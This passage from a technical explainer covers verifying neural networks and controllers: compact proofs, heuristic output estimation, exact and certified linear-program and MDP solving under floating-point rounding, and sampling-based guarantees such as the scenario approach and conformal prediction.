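Let S be the 64 by 64 matrix whose entry S[q, k] is the score of number k when the last number in the sequence is q. The network stores S as a product of four smaller matrices. A *singular value decomposition* expresses any matrix as a sum of pieces, each a column multiplied by a row, with a *singular value* that measures its size. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the first piece of S has size 7,440 and the second has size 15. The first piece barely depends on q and rises steadily with k, as the explanation predicts.

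The proof uses this structure as follows:

1. Split each of the four factors into one or two leading pieces and a leftover.
2. Expand the product. This gives 36 terms, of which 35 contain a leading piece and are therefore cheap to compute exactly.
3. Bound the last term, the product of the four leftovers. Only differences between scores in the same row affect the weights, so the program needs a bound on how much this term can change such a difference.
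4. Assume that the change always favours the wrong number, and count the sequences for which the network must still be right.

The largest change is really 1.85, but finding it requires multiplying out the leftovers, which the strategy is meant to avoid. One cheaper bound treats the leftover as a product AB of two matrices. For row r and columns i and j,

(AB)[r, i] − (AB)[r, j] ≤ Σ |A[r, k]| · (max B[k, ·] − min B[k, ·]), summed over k

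The absolute values discard the signs in A, so contributions that cancel in the real product add up instead. Applying the rule again inside the product avoids more multiplication, but it also loses more of this cancellation.

The next table compares several bounds for this network, and its last column converts them into units of number size. One unit equals about 7 here because the network divides these scores by √32 before using them.

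| Method | Largest change in a score difference | In units of number size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out the leftovers (true value) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Row rule, applied once | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four factors, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Row rule, applied through all four factors | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norms of the four factors, multiplied | 2,732 | 390 |

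With a bound of 43, the program cannot show that the largest number gets the most attention if another number is within 6 of it. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, takes even less computation, but it gives a bound larger than the whole range of 63 units. In a version of the proof that also splits the direct path, applying the row rule through all four factors instead of once cut the proved accuracy from 63.5% to 29.3%, with the same network and explanation.

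Splitting the attention matrix does not save computation for numbers up to 63, as the first table shows. It would do so only with a much larger vocabulary, since the computation needed to multiply out S grows with the square of the vocabulary size.

### Compounding structureless errors

Gross and colleagues call this problem *compounding structureless errors*. The leftover errors look like random noise, and their product is small because most of its terms cancel. But nobody has a short argument for why they cancel, so the proof must allow for the possibility that they all add up instead.

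For example, suppose that 100 independent errors have mean zero and a typical size (standard deviation) of 0.01. The variances of independent errors add up, so the typical size of the sum is

√(100 × 0.01²) = 0.1

The sum of 100 independent errors, each equally likely to be +0.01 or −0.01, is typically about 0.1 in size. If we know only that each error is at most 0.01 in size, the tightest bound we can prove on the sum is 100 × 0.01 = 1.0, which is ten times as large. For n errors the ratio is √n, so it reaches 100 for 10,000 errors. A proof that bounds each layer separately can lose such a factor at every layer, and these factors multiply. With a factor of 10 per layer, the bound is 1,000 times too large after three layers.

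Interval propagation also loses cancellations, but symbolic remainders can recover some of them by tracking how each error enters later results. Doing the equivalent for the attention matrix means multiplying out the leftovers, which makes the proof no longer compact. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short, human-readable reason why noise doesn't build up across layers, in which case better explanations would not remove the problem.

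### Later compact proofs

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to networks that combine two permutations of five objects into one. Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation and computes the margin by which its correct output exceeds every wrong one. It then bounds the difference between the idealised network and the real one, and counts an input as correct only if the margin is larger than this bound. This test applies the enlarged safety margin from earlier to a network's answers. The program ran three times faster than checking all 14,400 inputs and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Two earlier research groups had explained such networks in conflicting ways, and neither explanation on its own gave a useful bound.

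That result supports using compact proofs to choose between explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compared four interpretability methods against criteria from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs promising because they account for many of the criteria. They did not address whether the proofs can scale to large networks.

Researchers have had to write a new proof by hand for each network and task, which is one obstacle to scaling. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a general procedure based on a *crosscoder*, a learned dictionary that describes the activity in all of a network's layers with one set of features. The bound on the dictionary's error follows the earlier recursion for time steps, with layers in place of steps. Each layer adds new error, partly because the proof keeps only the strongest feature feeding each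 neuron and bounds the effect of the others. In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest feature accounted for only 30% of a neuron's total feature input on average. A training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no loss in the dictionary's accuracy. Even so, the procedure gives useful bounds only for individual layers of one type, and the errors are too large for a useful bound on the whole model.

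### Estimating the typical case

Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with *heuristic estimates* of what typically happens. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that funded their work, develops such estimates. Its algorithms estimate a network's average output from the weights, without running the network on sampled inputs. They summarize each layer's activity with a few statistics, such as means and covariances, and compute how the next layer changes them.

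Suppose a neuron's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Its output after a ReLU then has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34. The next neuron adds up 100 such outputs, half with weight 0.1 and half with weight −0.1. If we treat the outputs as independent, the sum has mean 0 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1² × 0.34) ≈ 0.58. Interval arithmetic, with every input limited to [−3, 3], gives a range of [−15, 15].

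*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to higher-order statistics, which describe how far the activity departs from a normal distribution. The paper tests the method on untrained networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. With two hidden layers, the squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of random sampling with the same number of operations. With four layers it was 10 to 100 times smaller, and with eight layers the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

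The method did especially well on rare events. Using as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling would usually have found no such event and estimated the probability as zero.

### What a heuristic estimate gives up

An estimate of this kind is not a bound, so it cannot replace a worst-case bound in a safety proof. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues prove a limit only on the squared error averaged over randomly drawn weights. By Markov's inequality, at most 1% of networks drawn this way have an error more than ten times the root-mean-square value. The theorem does not cover trained networks, because their weights are not random draws.

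The assumption of independence can also fail. If each pair of the 100 errors above had a correlation of just 0.1, the typical sum would be 0.33 instead of 0.1. In a real example, Gross and colleagues replaced the entries of their leftovers with random numbers of the same typical size, and the largest change in a score difference averaged 1.31. The true value is 1.85, about four standard deviations higher, so a proof that used 1.31 as a bound would contain an invalid link.

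For rare disasters, the error can be far larger. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Multiplying these gives an estimate of 10^−18, which sampling could never confirm. If the conditions were not independent, and a common cause always made them occur together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

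A wrong explanation does not invalidate a compact proof, but it can make a heuristic estimate inaccurate. The Alignment Research Center does not require the estimator to check the explanation, and expects accuracy only on average over the randomness of training. Nor does it require the explanation to be human-readable, so the explanation may be as large and as hard to understand as the network. In one of its examples, a network always outputs 1, but the explanation does not capture this and suggests an average of 0. After checking 100 of the 2^n possible inputs, the estimator should return 100/2^n, which is close to 0 for large n, whereas sampling would correctly give 1.

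*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's eventual aim as estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe and training the model until that estimate is acceptably small. This training could also reward weights for which the estimate is too low, so the plan requires an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it. No such estimator exists yet for trained networks of realistic size. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect that building one will require information about how training shaped the weights.

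## Turning a policy into a linear program or a decision process

To get a worst-case bound, an engineer can give an optimisation solver the *policy*, the rule by which a controller chooses its actions. Solvers accept only certain forms, so a ReLU network becomes a set of linear constraints, and a policy whose actions have uncertain results becomes a Markov decision process. Either translation can be exact or conservative. But the usual solvers compute in floating point and stop once their results barely change, so the value they report can fall on the unsafe side of the true value.

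### ReLU networks as linear constraints

A ReLU neuron computes y = max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. The sum is already linear, so only the maximum needs translating. Suppose that bound propagation has shown l ≤ z ≤ h, with l negative and h positive. Let a be an integer variable that is either 0 or 1. The neuron then satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes y ≤ z, so y equals z and z cannot be negative. If a = 0, then y ≤ 0, so y is 0 and z cannot be positive. The constraints therefore describe the neuron exactly.

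The emergency brake's equations of motion are linear too, so several steps of the closed loop fit into one mixed-integer linear program, the kind that FABRIC solves. For a neuron that could be on or off, the solver splits the problem into a branch with a = 0 and a branch with a = 1. With n such neurons, there can be 2^n branches.

The loose version lets a take any value between 0 and 1. Eliminating a then leaves

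y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l)

These constraints form a triangle around the graph of the ReLU, and an ordinary linear program can handle them without branching.

The braking controller from earlier sets u = max(0, z), where z = (15 − d)/5. For distances from 10 to 20 metres, z runs from −1 to 1, and the triangle allows any command up to (z + 1)/2. At 14 metres the true command is 0.2, but the linear program allows up to 0.6. If the engineer recomputes the bounds for distances from 14 to 20 metres only, z runs from −1 to 0.2, and the largest command allowed at 14 metres falls to the exact value of 0.2. Splitting the range can therefore recover precision without integer variables.

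Both versions need values of l and h that enclose z. If the engineer sets h = 0.1 for this controller, the constraints y ≥ z and y ≤ 0.1 together exclude every distance below 14.5 metres. The solver then proves safety only for the remaining situations, without any warning. A bound taken from samples can create an invalid link in this way.

Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use the loose route for plants with linear equations and bounded noise. They first bound the command above and below using linear bound propagation. For each face of the next enclosure, they pick the upper or lower bound according to the sign with which the command enters, then maximise over the current set with a linear program. This keeps the command tied to the state and avoids the growth in the lane example. Each solution is looser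 than that of an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, but takes much less time. They used part of the saved time to split the initial set, which reduced the conservatism tenfold in half the computation time.

### A policy acting under uncertainty

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of the next states for each action. In planning, the controller chooses the actions. When the policy is fixed, the actions can instead represent whatever the model does not specify, such as the weather or the vehicle's exact position within a grid cell. The worst-case failure probability is the highest probability of reaching a failure state, over all ways of choosing the actions.

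Suppose a vehicle is either far from an obstacle or near it. From far away, it stops safely with probability 0.9 and gets near with probability 0.1. Near the obstacle in clear weather, it crashes with probability 0.2 and otherwise stops. In fog, it crashes with probability 0.15, stays near with probability 0.5 and stops with probability 0.35. Fog has the lower crash probability over a single step, but a vehicle that stays near faces the risk again. If the fog persists, the probability p of eventually crashing satisfies p = 0.15 + 0.5p, so p = 0.3.

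A linear program finds this answer without trying every sequence of weather. It minimises p_far + p_near over non-negative values, subject to one constraint per action:

p_near ≥ 0.2

p_near ≥ 0.15 + 0.5·p_near

p_far ≥ 0.1·p_near

The minimum is at p_near = 0.3 and p_far = 0.03, which are the worst-case crash probabilities from the two states. *Efficient computation of exact solutions for quantitative model checking* (Giro, 2012) gives the general form of this correspondence.

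The engineer often knows the probabilities only within limits, for example because all the states in a grid cell share one entry in the model. An *interval MDP*, the kind of model that *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) analyses, stores a lower and an upper limit for each probability. If a vehicle near the obstacle crashes with probability 0.10 to 0.15, stays near with probability 0.4 to 0.5 and otherwise stops, the worst case has both probabilities at their upper limits, and the probability of an eventual crash is again 0.3. The link is sound if each interval contains the true probability for every state in the cell.

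### When value iteration stops too early

For large MDPs, most tools use *value iteration* instead of a linear program. It sets p = 1 in the failure states and p = 0 everywhere else, and then repeatedly updates every other state s by

p(s) ← max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′)·p(s′), summed over the next states s′

After k rounds, p(s) is the worst-case probability of failing within k steps. In the example, p_near takes the values 0.2, 0.25, 0.275 and 0.2875 and approaches 0.3 from below, so stopping too early understates the risk.

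Value iteration usually stops when no value changes by more than a tolerance such as 10^−6, but this doesn't bound the remaining error. Suppose that at each step a vehicle crashes with probability 10^−7, finishes its trip with probability 10^−7, and otherwise drives on. Crashing and finishing are equally likely, so the probability that it eventually crashes is 1/2. But the first round of value iteration raises the estimated crash probability from 0 to only 10^−7. This change is below the tolerance, so the algorithm stops and returns 10^−7.

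The earlier error recursion explains the failure. If each round multiplies the error by a factor L < 1, a final change of size c can leave an error of up to c·L/(1 − L). Here 1 − L is 2 × 10^−7, so a change of 10^−7 can leave an error of almost 0.5.

Established tools have made errors of this size. *Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* reports tests on a 41-state MDP, based on an example by Haddad and Monmege, where the true probability is 0.5. The model checker PRISM returned about 0.1943, and another, MRMC, returned 0.

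Haddad and Monmege's *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* fixes the stopping rule by computing a second, upper sequence that starts with p = 1 in every state that can still fail. In the fog example, the upper values for p_near are 0.65, 0.475 and 0.3875. The true probability always lies between the two sequences, so the algorithm can stop when they are close enough. An engineer who runs out of time still has a valid upper bound, though it may be loose.

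The upper sequence can get stuck on loops. If a vehicle near the obstacle could also wait there for a step, waiting would keep an upper value of 1 from ever decreasing, even though a vehicle that only waits never crashes. The algorithm therefore first finds such loops in the MDP's graph and merges the states in each one.

A correct stopping rule may also need far more rounds than the faulty one, which stopped after one round for the vehicle with the one-in-10-million risk. For that vehicle, the gap between the sequences after k rounds is (1 − 2 × 10^−7)^k, so reducing it to 10^−6 takes about 69 million rounds.

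### Rounding errors in a "sound" algorithm

Interval iteration is sound in exact arithmetic, but ordinary floating-point rounding can push either sequence past the true value. In *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021), Hartmanns gives a small Markov chain (an MDP with one action per state) in which the probability of reaching the target is 1/2 + 10^−18, so the statement "the probability is at most 1/2" is false. Established tools reported it as true, and the model checker Storm did so even with its "sound" option on.

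Double-precision numbers just above 1/2 are about 10^−16 apart, so ordinary rounding turns 1/2 + 10^−18 into exactly 1/2. With outward rounding, the upper bound would be at least the next double-precision number above 1/2 and the lower bound at most 1/2, so the tool would have to return "unknown".

Rounding can delete a transition from a model, even though an error of 10^−18 rarely matters in itself. Suppose a system keeps running with probability q = 1 − 10^−17 per step, and a program computes the failure probability as 1 − q. In double precision q rounds to 1, so the result is 0 and the model can never fail, although the real system eventually fails with probability 1.

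Hartmanns repairs interval iteration by rounding outward in every operation. This roughly doubled the running time when inline assembly was used to switch the processor's rounding mode. It added almost no time with AVX-512 instructions, which can each specify a rounding direction, and with a sequential variant of the algorithm.

The program must also round the input probabilities outward. A probability of 1/3, for example, has no exact floating-point form, so the program must store one number just below it and one just above. Outward rounding can slow convergence, and the lower and upper bounds may stop moving before they are as close as the requested precision requires. The bounds are still valid in that case.

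### Fixed-point certificates

Instead of trusting the program that computed a bound, an engineer can check the result. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, attach a certificate to each result for this purpose. Let B(x) be the result of applying one round of value iteration to a list x of claimed probabilities. For an upper bound, the check is

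B(x) ≤ x in every state

If this holds, every true worst-case probability is at most the claimed one, because value iteration from below starts under x and B preserves order, so no later round can rise above x. The inequalities are also exactly the constraints of the linear program, so any feasible solution gives a safe upper bound, even if it is not optimal.

The vehicle with the one in 10 million risk now needs only one line of arithmetic instead of 69 million rounds. For the claim x = 1/2, one round gives

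10^−7 + (1 − 2 × 10^−7)·(1/2) = 1/2

and the certificate is valid. For the faulty result x = 10^−7, one round gives nearly 2 × 10^−7, which is larger than x, so the checker rejects it.

Rounding a certificate up can make it invalid. In the fog example, the pair p_near = 0.3 and p_far = 0.03 is valid. Raising p_near alone to 0.31 violates the constraint on p_far, because 0.1 × 0.31 is more than 0.03.

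The reverse inequality x ≤ B(x) is not enough to prove a lower bound on the probability that a system reaches its goal. A state that only loops back to itself satisfies the inequality with x = 1 but never reaches the goal. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a *ranking function*, which gives each state a number of steps within which the goal is reachable. Every non-goal state with a positive claimed probability must have a finite rank. The looping state's rank would have to be at least one larger than itself, so it is infinite and the checker rejects the claim.

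In the experiments, interval iteration with ordinary rounding often produced invalid certificates because tiny errors broke the inequalities. Outward rounding helped, as did *smoothing*, which replaces B(x) with a weighted average of x and B(x) so that the values eventually move strictly in one direction. An exact algorithm in rational arithmetic always produced valid certificates when it finished, but neither it nor interval iteration was best on every model.

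Producing a certificate took up to about twice as long as the plain exact algorithm, and typically 1.5 to 4 times as long as plain interval iteration. Chatterjee and colleagues also verified a separate checker in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The checker usually finished within 30 seconds for models with up to about a million states. Generating certificates for models with more than 10 million states usually exceeded the time limit. The checker starts from the finished MDP, so it would miss an error made in translating the engineer's model description into that MDP.

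### A verified solver and an exact one

*A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) verifies the solver itself instead of its results. The Isabelle/HOL proof runs from the mathematical definition of an MDP to low-level code with outward rounding. The proof requires all numbers to be non-negative, because the product of two lower bounds may otherwise not be a lower bound for the product. For example, −2 is a lower bound for 1, but (−2) × (−2) = 4 is not a lower bound for 1 × 1. Probabilities meet this condition automatically.

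Kohlen and colleagues tested the program on 49 benchmark instances with 1 million to 100 million states. It was about as fast as unverified implementations and reached a gap of 10^−6 on every instance. The proof guarantees that the floating-point bounds are valid but not that they converge. It also assumes that the MDP was built correctly and that the harmful loops were already merged, and unverified code did that preparation.

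One reason to go this far is that published algorithms can contain mistakes. According to Kohlen and colleagues, the pseudocode of one "sound" variant of value iteration has an omission that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models, so an ordinary test could easily miss it.

Giro avoids rounding in the final answer by solving the linear program exactly. A model checker first uses floating-point arithmetic to find a candidate worst-case action for each state. Giro converts these actions into a starting point for the simplex algorithm, which then runs in exact fractions. The algorithm only has to confirm them if they are optimal, and otherwise improves them until it reaches the exact optimum. In Giro's experiments, this was much faster than starting the exact calculation from the default point.

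### Dual certificates for linear programs

A proof about a ReLU network usually needs a lower bound on a minimum, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle. A feasible solution can't provide one, because a better solution may exist. A *dual certificate* is a list of non-negative multipliers, one per constraint, that combine the constraints into a proof of the bound. Take the program

minimise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 2, 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3, 0 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 10

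Multiplying x₁ + 2x₂ ≥ 2 by 0.4 and 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3 by 0.2, and adding the results, gives

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

The point (0.8, 0.6) reaches this value, so 1.4 is the minimum. Anyone can check the bound by hand without knowing how the solver found the multipliers.

Now suppose that a floating-point solver returns 0.4001 and 0.2001. The same formula claims a minimum of 0.4001 × 2 + 0.2001 × 3 = 1.4005, which is false. If safety required a distance of at least 1.4002 metres, this claim would certify an unsafe system. The error becomes visible when we write out the combined constraint:

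1.0004x₁ + 1.0003x₂ ≥ 1.4005

The left side is no longer the objective. The difference, 0.0004x₁ + 0.0003x₂, is the *residual*, and since neither variable exceeds 10, it is at most 0.007. Subtracting it gives a bound that holds for every feasible point:

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.4005 − 0.007 = 1.3935

Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, use outward rounding and interval arithmetic to make such corrections rigorous. For multipliers y ≥ 0, constraints Ax ≥ b and objective c·x, the general formula is

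c·x ≥ b·y + Σ min of r_j·x_j over the range of x_j, with r = c − Aᵀy

The solver can find y by any method, as long as the program encloses the rounding errors in this one formula. The correction takes little computation, but its size depends on the ranges of the variables. If x₁ and x₂ could each be as large as 1,000, we would have to subtract 0.7, and with no upper limits this formula would give no bound. Neural network proofs usually already have these ranges from the bound propagation that supplied l and h. Keil's *Verified Linear Programming* presents a theorem by Jansson that gives the same bound when all the ranges are finite and also covers some problems with unlimited variables.

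Another repair is to divide both multipliers by 1.0004, which makes the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ at most 1. Since neither variable is negative, x₁ + x₂ is then at least 1.4005/1.0004, or just over 1.3999. *Valid Linear Programming Bounds for Exact Mixed-Integer Programming* corrects multipliers in more general problems by a projection followed by a shift.

| Multipliers | Bound | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
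| Exact: 0.4 and 0.2 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Approximate: 0.4001 and 0.2001 | 1.4005 | No |
| Approximate, residual subtracted | 1.3935 | Yes |
| Approximate, divided by 1.0004 | 1.3999 | Yes |

A proof that uses an exact ReLU encoding needs a valid bound in every branch. The solver discards a branch when its linear program shows that no violation is possible there, so one false bound can make the solver discard a branch that contains a violation. Neumaier and Shcherbina give an example on which many leading mixed-integer solvers failed, although its coefficients and solution were all small integers.

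Some branches have no feasible point. The certificate for such a branch combines the constraints into a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. With slightly wrong multipliers, the result might be 0.0001x₁ ≥ 1, which is still impossible if x₁ ≤ 10.

*Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2024) avoids residuals by using an exact solver. The solver is unverified, but a verified program checks its dual solution in rational arithmetic and rejects it if it is incorrect. The largest linear program in the experiments had 79,978 constraints and came from a model of 19 networked computers with about half a million states. The whole run took 92 seconds. For larger networks, the solver could not find an exact rational solution. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz suggest using floating-point solvers instead, with a certified error bound that the rest of the proof takes into account.

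### Sum-of-squares certificates

Proofs that use polynomials, for example as barrier functions, often require showing that a polynomial is never negative. One way is to write the polynomial as a sum of squares. If φ is a list of monomials such as (1, x), the expression φᵀGφ is a sum of squares when the symmetric matrix G is *positive semidefinite*, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalue. Semidefinite solvers search for such a matrix in floating point, so the matrix they return may have a slightly negative eigenvalue or reproduce the polynomial only approximately.

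Henrion, Ibrahim and Magron (2026), in *Exact certification for conic optimization over quadratic modules*, show how rounding can destroy a proof. To prove that x ≥ −1 on the interval from −1 to 1, we can write

x + 1 = ½(1 + x)² + ½(1 − x²)

Both terms are non-negative on the interval. If rounding changes the multiplier of 1 − x² from ½ to 0.4999, the rest of the expression must be 0.5001 + x + 0.4999x². The matrix of this polynomial has determinant 0.5001 × 0.4999 − 0.25 = −10^−8, so the polynomial is not a sum of squares and the certificate is invalid.

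We can fix this by proving a slightly weaker bound. Since 1 = ½(1 + x²) + ½(1 − x²), adding a constant ε to the left side lets us add ½ε(1 + x²) to the damaged square term and ½ε to the multiplier. With ε = 2 × 10^−8, the determinant becomes positive, and we have an exact proof that x ≥ −1 − 2 × 10^−8.

Henrion and colleagues generalise this to polynomials in several variables on balls and boxes. They round all the solver's numbers to fractions, compute the remaining error exactly, and add just enough of a known sum of squares to cover it. On a box, their simplest test multiplies the size of this error by the number of monomials in φ, which is 35 for four variables and monomials up to degree three.

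The engineer can also leave a margin before solving by requiring every eigenvalue of G to be at least 10^−6. Later corrections smaller than 10^−6 in Frobenius norm then can't make an eigenvalue negative. The solver's own tolerance does not provide this margin, because it also allows errors in the unsafe direction.

Some problems leave no margin for rounding error. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2013), in *Certification of Bounds of Non-linear Functions*, use a standard method of rounding and projection to convert solver output into fractions that the proof assistant Coq can check. They note that this method fails when the semidefinite program is not *strictly feasible*, meaning that no solution has all its eigenvalues above zero. For example, the polynomial x² − 2xy + y² equals (x − y)², but with φ = (x, y) its only matrix has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. If rounding changes the −2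 to −2.0002, the polynomial equals −0.0002 at x = y = 1.

Lowering the bound by a small constant works if the safety margin is large enough, but not if the proof requires a value of exactly zero, as with a Lyapunov function, which must be zero at the equilibrium. In that case, the engineer has to find the directions in which the matrix is exactly zero, remove them from the problem, and round only what remains.

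## Replacing a distribution with samples

The proofs in the previous section start from something an engineer can write down, such as a network's weights or a table of transition probabilities. No one can list every situation that an emergency brake will meet, so an engineer has to draw a finite sample from recordings or a simulator and generalize from it. The conclusion is statistical and applies only to the distribution the sample came from.

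### What failure-free trials prove

Suppose the brake completes n simulated stops without a crash, each drawn independently from the same distribution. If it really crashed in a share p of stops, the probability of such a clean record would be (1 − p)^n. To rule out a crash rate of 0.1% or more with 99% confidence, we need

0.999^n ≤ 0.01, or n ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.999 ≈ 4,602.9

With 99% confidence, 4,603 stops without a crash are enough to rule out a crash rate of one in 1,000 or higher. A test that allows one crash needs 6,636 stops. In general, ruling out a small failure rate p at this confidence takes about 4.6/p failure-free trials, or 4.6 million for a rate of one in a million.

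The 99% means that if the brake crashed in 0.1% of stops or more, at least 99% of tests of this size would reveal it. It is not the probability that the brake is safe, which also depends on how plausible a safe brake was before the test.

The number of trials required does not depend on the size of the network or the number of state variables. However, the trials must be independent, so 4,603 frames from one drive don't count as 4,603 trials. They must also all test the same unchanged controller, so an engineer who repairs it after a crash has to start the count again.

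### The scenario approach

The calculation above tests a claim that the engineer chose before seeing the data. Often the data should determine the claim, such as the smallest error bound that covers every sample. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys the *scenario approach* to such problems. The engineer starts with an optimisation problem that has one constraint for every possible situation, then solves it using only the constraints for N sampled situations.

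If the problem is convex and has d unknowns, the solution violates the constraint in at most a share ε of new situations, with confidence 1 − β, provided that

Σ C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^{N−i} ≤ β, summed over i = 0, …, d − 1

With one unknown (d = 1), only the term (1 − ε)^N remains, which is the probability of N trials without a failure. So with 99% confidence, at least 99.9% of new errors will be no larger than the largest of 4,603 sampled errors. Each additional unknown lets the solution fit the samples more closely, so the same guarantee needs more samples, about 13,100 for six unknowns.

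### Coverage and confidence in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction computes a similar bound by ranking errors. The engineer measures the error in n held-out cases and takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the bound. If a new case comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. For n = 100 and α = 5%, the bound is the 96th smallest error, and a new error is no larger than this with probability at least 96/101, or just over 95%.

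This 95% is an average over new cases and possible calibrations. To judge a single bound, we need to separate the two. *Coverage* is the share of new cases that obey a bound once the engineer has computed it. *Confidence* is the share of calibrations that produce a bound with the promised coverage. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of POLAR, point out in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* that the difference is large in practice. With 100 calibration errors and a promised coverage of 95%, the results are as follows.

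| Error used as the bound | Calibrations whose coverage is below 95% |
|---|---|
| Fifth largest | 43.6% |
| Second largest | 3.7% |
| Largest | 0.6% |

In 1,000 repeated calibrations, the measured shares for the first two rows were 44.2% and 3.7%. An engineer usually calibrates once and builds one certificate, so a bound that fails in over 40% of calibrations is a weak basis for a safety claim. Using the second largest error instead increased the volume of the final sets by 27%. With 5,000 calibration errors, the same confidence required only 3% more volume.

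### Widening the reachable set of a surrogate

A conformal bound becomes a reachable set when we combine it with a surrogate:

1. Train a simple model g of the real system f.
2. Compute a set that contains every output of g for the allowed inputs.
3. Measure the difference between f and g on new samples, and use conformal prediction to bound it.
4. Widen the set from step 2 by that bound.

The widened set's coverage is at least that of the error bound, however inaccurate g is. The samples in step 3 must be separate from the training data, because g fits its training data better than new data.

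For a whole trajectory, the engineer can divide the error at each step by its typical size and keep the largest result. One calibration then covers all the steps, which avoids a union bound over time.

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) applies the recipe to networks that assign a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. One network for street scenes has 12.5 million parameters and 8.3 million outputs. An earlier version of the method used a small trained ReLU network as the surrogate, but analysing it ran out of time or memory when many pixels could change. The new surrogate runs the original network and, after compressing the outputs to fewer dimensions, moves the result to the nearest point in the convex hull of 4,000 earlier outputs. This surrogate is no simpler than the original network, but step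 2 becomes trivial because all the surrogate's outputs lie in a known set. An analysis took 18 minutes on average.

The guarantee covers random changes to one image, drawn from a stated distribution, such as darkening some of its bright pixels. An attacker would instead search for the most harmful change, and might find a rare perturbation that changes the class of a pixel the method labels "robust".

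Nath, Yin and Chou (2026), in *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, analyse robots with up to 28 state variables over as many as 400 steps. They train a network to map the state into a space with more dimensions, where the motion is approximately linear, and a second network to map it back. The verifier then has to bound only these two networks, instead of a nonlinear function at every step. For a quadcopter with 12 variables and 200 steps, their method took 0.7 seconds, compared with 2,153 seconds for a deterministic analysis of the nonlinear system.

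Nath and colleagues calibrate on 100 trajectories and promise 99% coverage on four of their five robots. With so few trajectories, the conformal rule uses the largest calibration error as the error bound. There is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that all 100 calibration errors fall in the lowest 99% of the distribution, in which case the bound covers less than 99% of new cases. Guaranteeing 99% coverage with 95% confidence would take 299 trajectories. In tests, the sets for these four robots contained every trajectory, partly because a set can contain a trajectory whose error exceeds the bound.

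*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* learns the system's dynamics and a control policy together. After calibrating on 1,000 trajectories for 90% coverage, it computes widened sets for 2,000 new starting states and counts how many avoid the unsafe region. If a share v of them pass, the paper's lower bound on the probability of safety is

(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2 × 2,000))) × 0.9 × (1 − δ), with δ = 0.05

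The square root, about 0.03, allows for chance in the choice of starting states. Even if every starting state passes, the bound is only 83%.

The theorem also assumes that the 90% coverage holds separately for every starting state. Standard conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states, and the model might predict worst from the states that pass. We can avoid the assumption by adding the probabilities of the two ways to fail. If at least 97% of starting states pass and at most 10% of runs exceed the error bound, then at least 87% of runs are safe. The 10% must then hold for the particular calibration the engineer used, which requires a confidence statement.

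### When the policy or the starting states change

Each of these guarantees depends on conditions staying as they were during calibration.

| Method | Calibration samples | Coverage | Confidence | What must stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues | 8,000 altered images | 99.9% | 99.7% | The image and the distribution of changes to it |
| Nath and colleagues | 100 trajectories | 95% or 99% | Average only | The planner, the controller and the distribution of starting states |
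| *Conformal Reachability* | 1,000 trajectories | 90% | Average only | The policy and the distribution of starting states |

Nath and colleagues can reuse one calibration for many planned paths, as long as the same planner produces them. But the coverage is an average over those paths, so it can be lower for a difficult path. Changing the planner requires a new calibration, as does retraining the policy in *Conformal Reachability*.

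If we know how far the distribution can shift, we can adjust the guarantee. When no situation becomes more than w times as frequent as before, a failure rate of α rises to at most wα. Suppose 1% of the calibration drives took place in fog and 20% of later drives do. A failure rate of 0.1% could then rise to 2%. If the calibration included no fog, no finite w exists, so we can't use the old bound for the new conditions.

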